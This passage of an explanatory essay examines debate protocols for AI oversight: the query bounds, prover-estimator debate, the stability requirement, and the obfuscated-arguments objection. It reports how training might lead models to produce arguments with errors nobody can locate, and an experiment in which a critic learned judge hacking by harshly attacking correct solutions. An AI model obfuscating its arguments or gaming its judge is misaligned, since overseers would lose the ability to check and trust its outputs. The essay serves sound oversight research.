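If every claim had 99 subclaims, there would be 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level, and the judge would check only about 190 of them. The saving is smaller for deeper arguments. With ten rounds, the chance per debate would be less than one in a million, and reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three million debates.

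The protocol also requires a very reliable policy. If the policy's conclusion is true and it answers every subclaim correctly, it wins every debate, so one loss shows that something is wrong. But a policy that defends a true conclusion but loses 1 per cent of debates by mistake would have about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one debate in 190. Developers could tolerate a few losses, but they would need many more debates to distinguish a 1 per cent loss rate from the 1.6 per cent that a false answer might produce.

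### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. They treat the critic and judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims and asks $m$ questions about the subclaims at the lowest level. They assume that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and that no question appears twice at the lowest level. Then, whatever the checker's strategy, another possible set of human judgments reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most $m/\rho^d$.

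With few questions, some set of subclaims that could reverse the conclusion receives little attention. To give the right answer with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in both cases, the checker needs

$$m \geq (1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d.$$

For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and 95 per cent reliability, this means at least 58 questions. The protocol uses 190, which is at most about three times the minimum.

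The bound includes the critic's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment in the example with 970,299 subclaims, but the critic would have to consider every subclaim to find the right one.

The theorem treats human judgment as a black box, like the oracle in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods such as sum-check could get around this, but they leave open whether some weaker form of access to human judgment could help. They also suggest using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the policy. A trained critic may have learned where policies tend to make mistakes, which could help with typical arguments even though the worst-case bound still applies.

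### Do fragile arguments deserve distrust?

Supporters of these protocols consider stability a reasonable requirement for arguments that rely on human judgment. If reviewers misclassify one paper in 20, they will get about five of the 99 wrong, so a majority of one is very weak evidence about the literature. The policy also needs only one stable argument for its answer, even if its other arguments are fragile.

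*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports that such an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the basic claims. The construction combines the evidence by majority vote, John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Five studies that rely on the same faulty measurements would not count as independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often independent evidence exists in practice, and they question whether a judge could recognise it.

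A mathematical proof can be valid, however, even if one false step would have ruined it. If a proof has 1,000 steps and all of them matter, its sensitivity is 1,000. Arranging the steps in three levels that each branch ten ways leaves the sensitivity at $10^3$, or 1,000. The policy would lose with this proof under a low limit on sensitivity, while a limit high enough to allow it would require about 1,000 checks.

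Barnes made this objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the 2025 protocol. She pointed out that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, which means getting the judge to accept sound arguments, because a judge can already avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

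The definition of stability helps to clarify this disagreement. It limits the probability of a false conclusion to $\rho\varepsilon$, the sensitivity multiplied by the error rate, so the effect of sensitivity depends on how often steps are wrong. With a sensitivity of 1,000 and one error in 100 steps, the limit is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With one error in a million steps, the conclusion has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. A fragile argument therefore deserves distrust if its steps depend on fallible impressions, but much less if a reliable method has checked every step.

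Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that the policy prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover–estimator debate for less precise subclaims. This would not cover long programs and contracts in which every part matters but no formal proof is available.

Barnes sees more promise in a protocol that could test whether the debaters *would* find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so if she finds no error in a long proof, that is some evidence the proof is correct. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* outlines a possible test in which the critic makes up a similar problem, keeps the solution secret, and asks the policy to solve it. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two primes of its choice and ask the policy which interval contains a factor.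 If the policy can't answer, its claims about intervals for the original number deserve little trust. The approach doesn't work for every kind of problem, and nobody has shown how to create suitable test problems for an argument about icebergs.

Some knowledge may have no compact and stable argument to support it. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between languages without translated examples. The model may assign high confidence to a translation because of patterns in millions of other sentences, but have no short justification that a person could check.

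### Do trained models produce obfuscated arguments?

The direct evidence comes from human debates, from which Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that training could also lead models to obfuscate. The policy would not have to do this deliberately, because training will favour long arguments with errors that nobody can locate if they earn more reward than short ones with obvious errors.

A limited search found no published experiment that tests whether this happens. In the closest one, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models in prover–estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger language models judged the final subclaims. With 1-billion-parameter models, the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions didn't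 clearly improve either. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the models could learn from them. But they used small models and shallow debates, and the models failed to learn even without an adversary. They also did not measure obfuscation, so their results are weak evidence about whether capable models would use it.

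Other experiments have trained larger models in debate, but they measured different things. In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model both solved and criticised competition maths problems. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the weaker of two judge models increasingly accepted these attacks. The judge failed here, which is a different problem from neither debater being able to locate a flaw. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which also used maths problems, compares the judge's rewards with the accuracy of the answers and reports that debate can reduce the tendency to gain reward while losing accuracy.

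In the discussion of the 2025 protocol, Irving said that most follow-up experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. A direct test would need arguments with known errors and a measure of whether each model could find them. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a different kind of data set, in which debaters would see a textbook's proof and argue about whether it used a particular theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking that each step was valid.
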